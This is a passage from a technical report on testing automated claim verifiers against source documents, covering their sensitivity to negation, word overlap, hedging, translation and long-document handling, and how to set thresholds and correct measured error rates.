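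In the negated summaries, the model flagged 68% of sentences in fiction, 56% in law and 54% in science. Mujahid and colleagues expect high rates because a negated sentence can look contradictory on its own even if the summary as a whole means the same. But their printed example clearly reverses some statements. The original says that a type of neural network learns "from observations of fluid dynamics", and the rewrite says that it does not, so a verifier should reject that sentence.

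If every flagged sentence in the legal summaries really was wrong, and MiniCheck scored those sentences zero and the others as before, its average would fall from 0.84 to about 0.37. The measured average was 0.40, so a verifier that made no mistakes could have produced nearly the same drop. In that case, the verifiers to worry about would be those whose scores did not fall, such as AlignScore on fiction, where the average rose from 0.18 to 0.20.

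The entailment model may also have flagged harmless sentences. *SesameBERT* (2019) describes how such models can learn to predict a contradiction whenever the first text contains a negation word that the second lacks. A similar reaction to newly added negations would inflate the rates. To check for this, people would have to compare the rewrites with the sources, but Mujahid and colleagues did not attempt this because of the cost. An operator can make the comparison on a small test set, and should do so before concluding anything from negated claims.

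### Harmless edits and real corrections

The rewriting method comes from *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024), an earlier study of shorter documents. It includes a negation example whose meaning is easier to judge, in which "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" is rewritten to say that the author did not realize the test was not on the day they thought. The two versions mean practically the same thing, yet rewrites like this one often lowered the scores of UniEval and a smaller, earlier version of MiniCheck. So there probably is some real trouble with negation, although Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked their rewrites and one example can't show how common the trouble is.

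Each summary in their study contained an error that a person had corrected with minimal edits, so the effect of other edits on a verifier's score can be compared with the effect of the correction. The score should rise after the correction and stay about the same after a harmless rewrite. Scores from QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers, did not rise meaningfully after corrections. For most of the other verifiers, adding an irrelevant sentence copied from the source often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error, even though the uncorrected summary was still unsupported. Checking one sentence at a time avoids this particular problem.

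Adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries also raised the scores of the entailment-based and specially trained verifiers, by 0.10 to 0.15 on average in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests. In examples they chose for illustration, AlignScore's score for a claim about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76, and MiniCheck's score for a claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49. At a threshold of 0.5, only the PlayStation verdict changes, even though MiniCheck's score rose more.

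A prompted GPT-4o-mini was the most stable verifier in this study, but it relied partly on prior knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to support false claims. It scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, and made the corresponding mistake with unaltered articles in 0.2%. So stability under rewording doesn't guarantee that a verifier bases its scores on the source.

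### Word overlap

The copied sentences raised scores, which suggests that verifiers reward shared wording. Godbole and Jia looked for this effect directly in unaltered claims. For each claim, they calculated ROUGE-2 precision, the share of its adjacent word pairs that also appear in the document.

The stadium passage from the beginning of this report shows why the measure can mislead a verifier. The passage contains the words "before the renovations it held 1,500 spectators". The false claim "Before the renovations it held 5,000 spectators" has six word pairs, four of which appear in the passage. The supported claim "The venue now seats 3,000 people" has five word pairs, none of which appear there.

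Godbole and Jia sorted claims into five groups by overlap within each type of task. All five verifiers tended to have a low TNR on high-overlap claims, catching only about half of the unsupported ones in summaries and long answers. They also had a low TPR on low-overlap claims. Verifiers will therefore probably miss more errors when the writing model copies heavily and reject more good claims when it paraphrases freely.

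This is a correlation, and wording may not be the whole cause. Supported claims with little overlap often require an inference or combine several facts, which would make them harder to verify in any wording. When GPT-4o paraphrased whole summaries, MiniCheck's average moved by at most 0.01 on each of the three datasets, which gives some reason to think that this difficulty matters. But the paraphrases may have kept much of the original wording, and individual verdicts can change without moving the average, so MiniCheck may still be sensitive to wording. The best test would be to paraphrase an operator's own supported claims until the overlap is low and then count how many verdicts change.

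Researchers found the same shortcut years ago in entailment models. MNLI, the usual training set for these models, contains few pairs in which the second text reuses the words of the first without following from it. A model could therefore do well by predicting entailment whenever the words matched. That rule fails on "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", which use the same words but don't entail each other. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a test set of pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first. BERT, a leading language model of the time, did well on MNLI and poorly on HANS. An earlier test instead lowered the overlap by adding "and true is true" to the second text, which doesn't change the right answer.

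Training on entailment data may have led some verifiers to rely on word overlap, but that can't be the full explanation, since GPT-4-turbo does it too. Overlap is also weak evidence of support. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined the values that AI agents fill in when they call a software tool. About 73% of the values that the user's conversation supported appeared in it almost word for word, but so did 51% of the invented ones. Simple word matching had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.97 for a trained detector.

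### Numbers and hedges

Tests on numbers show why harmless rewrites are not enough. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, edited the figures in real-world claims while keeping the evidence the same. Some edits preserved the value, for example by writing digits as words, adding "about", or giving a range. Others changed or hid it. GPT-5.4 Pro accepted 78% of the true claims in their original form and 80% after the value-preserving edits, so on average it coped well with the new wording. (The two percentages come from somewhat different sets of claims, and flips in opposite directions could cancel.)

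A small Qwen3 model that Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned on unedited claims scored even better on harmless rewrites, accepting 96% of claims both before and after the edits. But it also accepted about 91% of claims after edits that made them false. Its verdicts were stable because they hardly depended on the numbers in the claims. Every test set of harmless rewrites should therefore include matching edits that change the meaning and should flip the verdict.

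Fine-tuning on all the types of edit brought the model to 91% on the value-preserving edits and 98% on the others, but a version trained just on randomly replaced numbers accepted only 18% of true claims when a range replaced the exact figure. Training on edited claims lowered accuracy when the evidence changed instead. On pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a revision, the model trained on all the edits was 78% accurate, against 91% without fine-tuning. For instance, it judged that "$24.9 million" supported a claim of more than $25 million. Training on changes to both claims and evidence gave about 98% accuracy on each test set.

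Hedging has a smaller effect. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, paired each scientific claim with a table or figure that supported it and an altered version that refuted it. They ran 11 open models ten times per claim and used the share of "support" answers as the score. Correcting the claims' grammar or improving their fluency made little difference, but rewriting them in a more cautious tone raised every model's average score on refuted claims by 0.02 to 0.09.

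Accuracy seldom changed significantly, because most scores were near 0 or 1 and a small shift did not move them across the 0.5 threshold. Flip rates were mostly below 15%, and some flips must come from random variation between runs. Verdicts are likely to flip more often for a verifier that gives many scores close to the threshold.

Here too, rewording can change a claim's meaning, since "roughly 30%" is easier to support than "30%". The shifts remained when Wu and colleagues removed rewrites that put hedges before numbers or comparisons. Four researchers judged a sample of 282 rewritten claims and found 82% consistent with the original. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.25), partly because they marked most rewrites as consistent, which lowers kappa. With nearly a fifth of the rewrites in doubt, changes in meaning could account for most of a flip rate of around 10%.

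### Translation, dialect and jargon

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, built evidence sets for 190 claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian. Models were less accurate in Greek and Romanian, and machine-translating those claims into English closed much, but not all, of the gap. Translating claims before verifying them is therefore worth trying, but the operator would need to remeasure the TPR and TNR on the translated claims.

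*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) has a measure that suits this purpose, although its own tests ask models about facts without giving them a source. The measure is the share of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in the other language. Simple agreement between the languages would also count claims that the model judged incorrectly in both.

Most evidence on dialect comes from related tasks. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that AI agents handling email did worse when requests were written in various English dialects, even when the agents had the right evidence. The requests were rewritten to use every documented feature of a dialect as densely as possible, so they represent a worst case. *When Claims Evolve* (2025), which tests the search for existing fact-checks, rewrote tweets in different dialects and used a language model to check whether the same fact-check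 still applied, the main claim was unchanged, and the text read naturally. These checks would work equally well for a verifier test, preferably with speakers of the dialect doing them.

The effect of specialist jargon is harder to isolate. The legal summaries come closest to testing it, and AlignScore's response to paraphrase there is a reason for caution when using it on court documents. But legal summaries also have long sentences and condensed arguments, so their vocabulary may not be the cause. An operator could test whether it is by having a specialist replace technical terms with plain equivalents in a few dozen claims, changing nothing else.

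## Testing on long documents

A verifier that is accurate on new subjects and wording can still fail on a lease or an annual report, because the document may be too long to process at once. Many fast verifiers accept about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that contracts often run to 15,000–30,000 tokens, clinical trial reports to 20,000–50,000, and regulatory filings sometimes to more than 100,000. The software around the verifier must then cut the document off, split it into chunks, or search it for relevant passages. Each method causes its own errors, so the operator should find out which one is in use before testing.

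### Cutting the document off

Truncation keeps the beginning of a document and discards the rest. Suppose a clause on page 40 of a contract sets the notice period at 30 days, but the verifier receives only the first 15 pages. Without that clause, a verifier that followed its definition of support would reject both the true claim that the period is 30 days and the false claim that it is 90. Truncation should therefore lower the TPR and leave the TNR unchanged.

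Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They collected stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, had a language model write responses about them, and inserted false passages into half the responses. The 337 test examples averaged about 17,500 tokens. A verifier with an 8,000-token limit had to truncate 95% of them and caught only 6% of the false content, so its main fault was letting errors through. A verifier that could read 32,000 tokens caught 55%.

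Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller verifier's low recall to evidence outside the visible window, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. An 8,000-token window holds about 46% of a 17,500-token document. If the relevant passages were spread evenly, and the smaller verifier matched the larger one's recall of 0.55 on passages inside its window, its overall recall would be about 0.25 (0.46 × 0.55), four times the measured recall.

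Unfamiliar length may account for some of the difference. The longest document in RAGTruth, LettuceDetect's training set, has 2,632 tokens, so even a full 8,000-token window would be unusually long for a verifier trained on it. Truncation could also matter. Verifiers of this type receive the document first, then the question, then the answer, so software that drops the end of the input would remove the answer. Liu and colleagues don't describe how they truncated the input. An operator can check for this fault by printing the text that reaches the model for one long document.

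The 55% recall is probably optimistic for a live system because a model inserted the errors on instruction, and such errors can be easier to detect than natural ones, as the HaluEval results showed. The false passages were labeled automatically. The larger verifier's F1 of 0.50 implies that slightly more than half of the content it flagged was supported.

A longer window also reduces accuracy on short texts. On RAGTruth, the 32,000-token verifier had a token-level F1 of 0.53, against 0.62 for LettuceDetect, though the two were closer when judging whole answers (77% against 79%). Liu and colleagues call these results comparable, but the token-level gap may matter to an operator who needs to highlight the exact words that lack support.

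A verifier also may not use everything in its window. In a separate test of the underlying model, Liu and colleagues hid a word and checked whether the model could recover it from an earlier mention. It did so reliably when the mention was up to about 2,000 tokens away, but struggled from about 4,000. When an answer follows a 17,500-token document, most of the evidence is further away than that. Some of the 55% may therefore come from telltale features of the inserted passages. Scoring the same answers against the wrong documents would help check this, because a verifier that relies on its source should then reject nearly all of them.

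### Taking the best score from many chunks

Splitting a long document into chunks lets the verifier check all of it. MiniCheck scores the claim against each 500-word chunk and keeps only the highest score, since one supporting passage is enough. But each additional chunk gives the verifier another chance to accept an unsupported claim.

If the verifier wrongly accepts an unsupported claim on a single chunk with probability f, and its errors on different chunks are independent, the probability of wrongly accepting the claim on a document of K chunks is

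1 − (1 − f)^K.

| Document length | Chunks | f = 2% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 words | 4 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 5,000 words | 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 20,000 words | 40 | 55% | 4% |

A verifier with a TNR of 98% on one-chunk documents would thus have a TNR of only 45% on 40-chunk documents. To keep the TNR at 98% on the longer documents, it would have to err on no more than about one chunk in 2,000.

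Real chunks are neither independent nor equally risky. A page about insurance is unlikely to make a verifier accept a claim about notice periods. Errors may also occur together, such as when a familiar-sounding claim misleads the verifier on every chunk. If they always occurred together, the error rate would stay at 2% however long the document was. The 55% is therefore a poor forecast of the error rate on long documents, but it is still a reason to measure the TNR on them.

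### Claims that need more than one chunk

Chunking can also make a verifier too strict. One clause of the contract might set the notice period at "the standard term", while a definition 30 pages earlier sets the standard term at 30 days. The whole document supports the claim that the notice period is 30 days, but no single chunk does.

Godbole and Jia isolated this effect by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B twice on documents of more than 500 words, once with the full text and once with 500-word chunks. Chunking lowered the TPR on all 12 datasets with documents that long. It raised the TNR on 11 and left it unchanged on the other. On average, the share of claims the verifier accepted fell by about 6 percentage points.

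| Dataset | TPR, full text | TPR, chunks | TNR, full text | TNR, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wice (Wikipedia sentences) | 84.4% | 63.3% | 86.5% | 90.6% |
| RAGTruth-Yelp | 80.9% | 71.5% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 92.3% | 83.0% | 24.4% | 37.8% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank (meeting summaries) | 90.6% | 82.0% | 63.7% | 69.6% |
| ClaimVerify | 90.3% | 89.9% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

Wice loses a quarter of its correct acceptances. On most of the other datasets, the two changes roughly cancel out, and balanced accuracy moves by about three points or less. AggreFact-CNN gains two points. Each of its claims is a whole summary, so a single chunk seldom contains everything needed to accept it, whether the summary is right or wrong.

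Results on ClaimVerify barely change, even though its web pages fill about four chunks on average, presumably because the evidence for each claim is in one place. The spread of the evidence seems to matter more here than the length of the document.

These results are consistent with the arithmetic about repeated chances, because the number of chunks affects the two errors differently. Suppose 15% of supported claims need passages from two chunks, and the verifier wrongly accepts an unsupported claim on 0.5% of chunks. On a four-chunk document, chunking could cause the verifier to reject up to 15% of supported claims, but it would accept only 2% of unsupported ones. On a 40-chunk document, chunking would still affect at most 15% of supported claims, while false acceptances would reach 18% if the errors are independent. Rejections caused by split evidence will therefore tend to be the larger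 problem on short documents such as web pages and news articles, and false acceptances on long ones such as contracts and filings. Longer documents may also spread their evidence across more chunks, which would make both error rates worse.

Godbole and Jia offer a simple measure for finding claims at risk of losing their evidence. It uses the word-pair overlap from the previous section:

R2-diff = overlap with the whole document − highest overlap with any single chunk.

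Suppose a claim has ten word pairs, and seven of them appear somewhere in the contract. If the chunk with the most matches contains only four, R2-diff is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the claim's wording draws on at least two chunks. If one chunk contains all seven, R2-diff is zero.

Among claims with a positive R2-diff, chunking changed more than 10% of verdicts from acceptance to rejection on 8 of 11 datasets, and fewer than 5% from rejection to acceptance on all 11. Among claims with an R2-diff of zero, it changed fewer than 10% of verdicts on 9 of the 11 datasets.

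R2-diff counts shared words, so it is zero for a claim that fully paraphrases two distant passages. In a very long document, it can also be positive just because common pairs such as "of the" and "in a" occur in different chunks. It works well for choosing claims to label by hand, but a zero doesn't show that a claim is safe.

Overlapping chunks would help when the evidence crosses a chunk boundary, but not when pieces of it are 30 pages apart, and they give unsupported claims more chances to pass. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) instead uses an encoder model such as BERT to process the document in parts and another component to combine the results, so the verdict doesn't have to rest on one chunk. The method outperformed similar-sized models and some based on large language models. The comparison used a dataset built for the purpose, so an operator would still have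 to test the method on their own documents.

### Retrieving passages

A system can also search the document for the passages most relevant to a claim and check the claim against only those. Mujahid and colleagues, whose rewriting tests appear in the previous section, studied this approach. They represented every sentence as an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. For each summary sentence, they picked a fixed number of source sentences with the closest embeddings and added w neighbouring sentences on each side of each one to form a snippet. The verifier scored the summary sentence against each snippet, and they kept the highest score.

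Because the number of snippets is fixed, a longer document doesn't give an unsupported claim more chances to be wrongly accepted. But if the search misses the evidence for a supported claim, the verifier lacks the evidence needed to accept it. Evidence split between two snippets is also lost, as it is with chunks.

The table gives the average scores on the original human-written summaries for snippets of one, three and five sentences (w = 0, 1 and 2).

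| Verifier | Law, 1 sentence | Law, 3 | Law, 5 | Science, 1 sentence | Science, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| MiniCheck | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| UniEval | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| BARTScore | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

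AlignScore's average on the legal summaries nearly doubles, from 0.36 to 0.64, although the summaries and judgments are unchanged. At a threshold of 0.5, a seemingly minor search setting could decide many verdicts. MiniCheck's average also rises on law, and from 0.11 to 0.19 on fiction, but falls slightly on science. The SummaC verifiers, which compare single pairs of sentences, gain little from the extra context.

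MiniCheck is the only one of the six that Mujahid and colleagues also ran on full documents. Its full-document averages, given in the previous section, were 0.84 on law, 0.56 on fiction and 0.32 on science, far above the 0.60, 0.19 and 0.15 it averaged with five-sentence snippets. If most sentences in the human-written summaries are supported, this gap suggests that retrieval often misses the supporting evidence.

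Mujahid and colleagues treat the higher scores from longer snippets as an improvement. But they had no human labels, and a verifier that accepts claims more readily when it sees more text would produce the same rise. Labelled claims can separate the two explanations. If the extra context helps, the TPR should rise while the TNR stays about the same.

They also tested whether verifiers do worse on claims that condense a lot of material. They measured a claim's information density as the average similarity between its embedding and those of all the sentences in the source. A broad statement about a court's reasoning scores higher than a statement of the hearing date because it resembles many sentences in the judgment rather than only a few.

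As density rose, scores fell steadily on the legal summaries and less strongly on fiction. AlignScore and BARTScore fell most sharply, while UniEval and MiniCheck were more stable. On the science summaries, many scores rose instead. Those summaries each draw on several papers, and Mujahid and colleagues suggest that a claim similar to many source sentences may be one that several papers repeat, which would make it easier to confirm.

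So density does not distinguish evidence scattered in fragments from the same evidence stated many times, although the two call for opposite expectations. The lower scores on law could also be correct, if broad summary sentences really are less well supported. Density still complements R2-diff for choosing claims to label, because it can pick up scattered evidence that shares no wording with the claim.

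### Language models with long windows

Current general language models can take in most contracts whole, so they don't need any of the three methods. But they may still use a passage poorly when it is surrounded by a lot of other text. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers placed the evidence for each claim at 11 positions within filler text, at total lengths of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The models then judged whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim.

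Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence was at the beginning or end of the text, and it tended to fall as the text got longer. On FEVEROUS, a set of claims about Wikipedia content, Llama-3.1-70B scored 62% with no evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. With the evidence at the very beginning, it scored at least 83% at every length. When the evidence came 70% of the way through an 8,000-token text, accuracy dropped to 64%, only two points above the score with no evidence.

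The same model did even worse on ClimateFEVER, which contains claims about the climate. It scored 83% from memory alone, but 44% when the evidence was 80% of the way through an 8,000-token text. The filler evidently lowered accuracy in addition to hiding the evidence, since the model would have scored far higher by ignoring the whole text. Bernardelle and colleagues report only accuracy for these combinations, so it is unclear whether the model accepted or rejected too many claims.

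Accuracy did not always fall as documents got longer. Qwen3-32B, the most stable of the five models, often did worst at 4,000 tokens and best at 16,000. With the evidence in the middle, its accuracy on FEVEROUS was 76% at 4,000 tokens and 83% at 16,000. An operator who tests two lengths and interpolates could therefore badly misjudge accuracy at the lengths in between.

The filler was a Wikipedia article about llamas. A real filing surrounds the evidence with similar clauses and figures, which are probably harder to ignore. The evidence also stayed in one block, so the test shows the effect of moving it but not of spreading its parts across the document. The five models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

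Salili (2026) tested smaller commercial models from four developers, including Gemini-2.5-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku, on finding facts in long texts and drawing inferences from them. Performance fell significantly when the relevant facts were spread across the text. Prompts telling the models not to make anything up also led them to overlook or refuse to confirm facts that were in the text. The task was question answering, but verifier prompts often contain similar instructions, so the TPR is worth measuring with and without them.

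### Financial filings

To test on realistic documents, Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM*, paired questions about financial filings with correct and hallucinated answers, then varied the length of the surrounding text and the position of the evidence. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, report that each example starts with a passage of about 500 tokens from a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and that real filing text is added around it to bring the total to between 2,000 and 30,000 tokens. The evidence appears at the beginning, middle or end.

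Ji and colleagues found that models without special training had severe difficulty detecting hallucinations in these long contexts, and that detection got worse as the texts grew longer. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on similar data substantially improved its detection.

Chen, Zhu and Wang got a different result for length. They generated new hallucinations of nine kinds from PHANTOM's questions and tested a prompted language model on them. The model missed 19% to 24% of the hallucinations in each quarter of the examples, grouped by context length from shortest to longest.

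This is weak evidence that length is harmless. About 89% of their examples were hallucinations (3,654 of 4,085), and the miss rate covers only these. Long contexts could have led the detector to reject many more correct answers without changing the miss rate. The detector's overall accuracy was 80%, lower than if it had flagged every example. Chen, Zhu and Wang later raised accuracy to 96% with a revised prompt, but that prompt also gave the model the correct answer, which a verifier doesn't have in real use. If the first prompt also included the correct answer, the model could have compared it with the answer being checked without reading the filing, and it would be unsurprising that the miss rate stayed flat as length increased.

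In their analysis of 15,443 pairs of PHANTOM's original answers, the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the correct ones 35. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, while at least half of the correct ones had 25 or fewer. A rule that accepts every answer under 28 words and rejects the rest would therefore have a TNR of 100% and a TPR of at least 50%, for a balanced accuracy of 75% or more, without checking any answer against its filing. A model fine-tuned on such data could learn this rule. Before trusting a long-document benchmark, an operator should compare verifiers on supported and unsupported answers of similar length.

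### Grouping results by length and distance

An operator can investigate these failures with the local sample described earlier if the annotators also mark the evidence for their labels. For each supported claim, this means the passages a reader needs to confirm it. For each claim the document contradicts, it means the contradicting passage. The operator can then measure the length of the document, the position of the evidence and, for supported claims, the distance between the first and last passages needed.

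The TPR should be broken down by both document length and evidence distance. An invented verifier that splits documents into chunks might produce these results:

| Document length | Evidence in one place | Evidence over 1,000 words apart |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 words | 92% | 68% |
| Over 10,000 words | 91% | 66% |

Here the TPR depends on the distance between pieces of evidence and hardly at all on document length, which is the pattern chunking would cause. Truncation would instead cause a sudden drop for claims whose evidence lies past the cutoff. If the TPR fell with length even when the evidence was all in one place, the likely causes would be a search that misses the passage or a model that uses distant text poorly.

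Most unsupported claims have no evidence whose distance can be measured, so the true negative rate (TNR) can be grouped only by document length or number of chunks. If the TNR falls steadily as the number of chunks increases, that would suggest that each extra chunk gives the verifier another chance to accept an unsupported claim.

Claims with widely separated evidence are usually rare, so their groups will be small. The operator can use R2-diff and information density to find more of them, but should keep these extra claims out of the overall TPR.

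Long documents also tend to differ from short ones in subject and style, so a difference between the rows may have little to do with length. A padded test avoids this problem. The operator takes labelled claims with short sources and surrounds each source with real text from other documents of the same type, much as PHANTOM does, to reach lengths such as 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. For claims that need two passages, the operator keeps the total length fixed and widens the gap between the passages. The operator then compares the verdicts on each claim across versions and counts how many change in each direction.

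A notice clause in padding taken from another contract could support or contradict the claim being tested. Changing the names of the parties does not prevent this if the claim refers only to "the agreement". Testers should search the padding for anything relevant to the claim and remove it before running the verifier.

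## Setting the threshold and correcting the measured error rate

An operator can also use the claims labeled for these tests to set the threshold. The same labels help correct the rejection rate when the operator uses that rate to estimate how often a writing model makes unsupported claims.

### Why 0.5 has no fixed meaning

A threshold of 0.5 can mean different things in different domains, because scores are seldom calibrated so that half of all claims scoring 0.5 are supported whatever the documents. For example, a new domain can lower every score by 0.2 without changing the ranking of the claims, and every claim that would have scored between 0.5 and 0.7 then falls below the threshold.

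*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found this pattern in a related task, judging whether a question can be answered from the text provided. The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions on every dataset, but the best threshold varied. Choosing a threshold for each dataset improved results by 2.7% to 23.7% without changing the score. A verifier that does badly in a new domain may therefore need only a new threshold, provided it still ranks supported claims above unsupported ones.

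Rescaling the scores may also help. In *BELIEFRAG* (2026), the median score for whether a system had enough evidence to answer differed by 0.352 across six datasets. A rescaling fitted on one of them reduced the difference to 0.048. But similar medians don't guarantee similar error rates, and a dataset with more answerable questions should have a higher median.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), however, found that moving thresholds for scoring single claims from one dataset to another reduced performance by at most 0.028. Thresholds transferred poorly between scoring methods. Operators should therefore choose a new threshold whenever they replace the verifier, and check whether the old one still works when they change domain.

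Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, criticize entailment-based verifiers for needing a separate threshold for each dataset. They instead prompt a language model to treat each claim as a true-or-false question about the document. This removes the explicit threshold, but the model can still be stricter on one kind of text than another, as GPT-4-turbo was in the tests by Godbole and Jia. If the verifier returns only a verdict, the operator can't correct this by adjusting a threshold.

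A default threshold can also fail to improve the text. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) scored claims by how far several language models agreed on them. On a set of medical questions, 55.7% of answers contained no unsupported claim both before and after filtering at a threshold of 0.5. The unsupported claims did not have distinctly worse scores than the others, so the filter could do little to separate them.

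### Choosing for a purpose

Suppose 1,000 labelled claims include 50 unsupported ones, and a verifier gives these invented results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Supported, rejected (of 950) | Unsupported, accepted (of 50) | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Share of claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 20 | 98% | 60% | 79% | 4.9% |
| 0.6 | 95 | 8 | 90% | 84% | 87% | 13.7% |
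| 0.9 | 380 | 1 | 60% | 98% | 79% | 42.9% |

An operator who must miss as few errors as possible would choose a threshold of 0.9 and lose 40% of the supported claims. The threshold of 0.6 has the highest balanced accuracy. Of the three, 0.3 gives the best estimate of how often the writing model errs, because the verifier then rejects 4.9% of claims and 5% are actually unsupported. The estimate is close even though the verifier filters poorly at this threshold, because the 20 errors it misses are nearly offset by the 19 supported claims it wrongly rejects.

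If the operator can say how much worse a missed error is than a mistaken rejection, they can calculate which threshold to use. If a missed error is c times as bad, the total harm is 8c + 95 at a threshold of 0.6 and c + 380 at 0.9. Of the three thresholds, 0.3 gives the lowest total when c is below about 6, 0.6 when c is between about 6 and 41, and 0.9 when c is above about 41.

Tuning for balanced accuracy also implies a value of c, which is set by the mix of claims in the sample rather than chosen by the operator. Balanced accuracy gives the 50 unsupported claims the same total weight as the 950 supported ones, so one missed error counts as much as 19 mistaken rejections. If half of the claims were unsupported, one missed error would count as much as one mistaken rejection.

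The earlier advice to keep tuning and test claims separate applies whatever the goal, because the threshold that scores best among many does so partly by luck. None of these choices comes with a statistical bound, which requires the conformal calibration described in the next section.

### Correcting the rejection rate

An operator who sets the threshold for another purpose, or whose verifier returns only a verdict, can correct the rejection rate afterwards with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. This method was published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Godbole and Jia call it "adjusted counts". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for tests in which one language model grades another.

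The derivation, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also sets out, starts from the two sources of rejected claims. Some are unsupported claims that the verifier catches, and the rest are supported claims that it rejects by mistake. If r is the share of claims it rejects and π is the share that are unsupported, then

r = π × TNR + (1 − π)(1 − TPR).

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

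r = (1 − TPR) + π(TPR + TNR − 1),

and solving for π gives the correction:

π = (r + TPR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Suppose the hospital's verifier, with its TPR of 90% and TNR of 75%, rejects 20% of a new batch of claims. The estimated share of unsupported claims is then 0.10/0.65, or about 15%. In a batch of 1,000, about 154 claims would be unsupported. The verifier would correctly reject about 115 of them and wrongly reject about 85 of the 846 supported claims, for a total of 200 rejections.

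Suppose the batch comes from a different department, where the TNR is 50%. The true share of unsupported claims is then 0.10/0.40, or 25%. The verifier catches 125 of 250 unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 75 of 750 supported ones, which again makes 200 rejections. Because the rejection rate is the same in both cases, it can't be used to tell them apart. An operator who applied the old TNR would report 15% instead of 25%, which is further off than the uncorrected 20%.

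The correction therefore works when only the share of unsupported claims has changed. If the TPR or TNR also differs on the new documents, the correction uses old values that are wrong for them. The earlier tests on wording, length and writing model showed that such differences are common.

### How precise the correction is

Even without any shift, the correction adds uncertainty because the operator estimates the TPR and TNR from a sample. In the hospital example, a one-point error in the TPR moves the estimate by about 1.3 points, compared with about 0.2 for the same error in the TNR. The TPR error matters more because most claims are supported, so a small change in the share of them wrongly rejected affects many claims. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false alarms cause most of the bias when violations are rare.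 With the hospital's 240 supported and 60 unsupported labelled claims, the 95% interval around the 15% estimate runs from roughly 10% to 21%, even if the rejection rate is known exactly.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calculates such an interval by resampling. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a paper were similar, and people labelled 164 pairs to measure its error rates. In each of 10,000 rounds, the procedure resampled the 82 papers, drew new error rates from a range consistent with the labelled pairs, and applied the formula. The interval accounts for small samples but still depends on the error rates being the same across all 65,704 pairs.

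The formula can also give impossible results. With a TPR of 90%, any rejection rate below 10% produces a negative estimate. This may be chance, or the verifier may wrongly reject fewer claims in the new domain than in the old one. Godbole and Jia replace negative results with zero and results over 100% with 100%, which keeps the estimate within range but hides a possible sign that the verifier's accuracy has changed.

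A rejection rate of zero is even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that flagged nothing in one set of conversations with a transaction agent, but in tests it detected only about a fifth of known fault patterns. If a judge caught 20% of faults and raised no false alarms, a flag rate of 10% would imply that half of the cases were faulty. The paper offers such figures only as illustrations, because it measured detection by fault pattern and the formula needs the detection rate per conversation turn. An operator would create the same mismatch by using the TPR and TNR for single claims to correct the rejection rate for whole answers.

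### Four methods on RAGTruth

Godbole and Jia tested these methods on RAGTruth, in which six language models wrote the answers. For each of RAGTruth's four sources, they used the labels on one model's claims to tune the threshold of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B or to calculate its TPR and TNR. They then estimated the error rates of the other five models, and repeated this with each model as the calibration model. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and labelled error rates, in percentage points.

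| Source | No adjustment | Adjusted counts | Threshold tuned for zero bias | Threshold tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| MARCO (web-search questions) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Recent News | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Yelp | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

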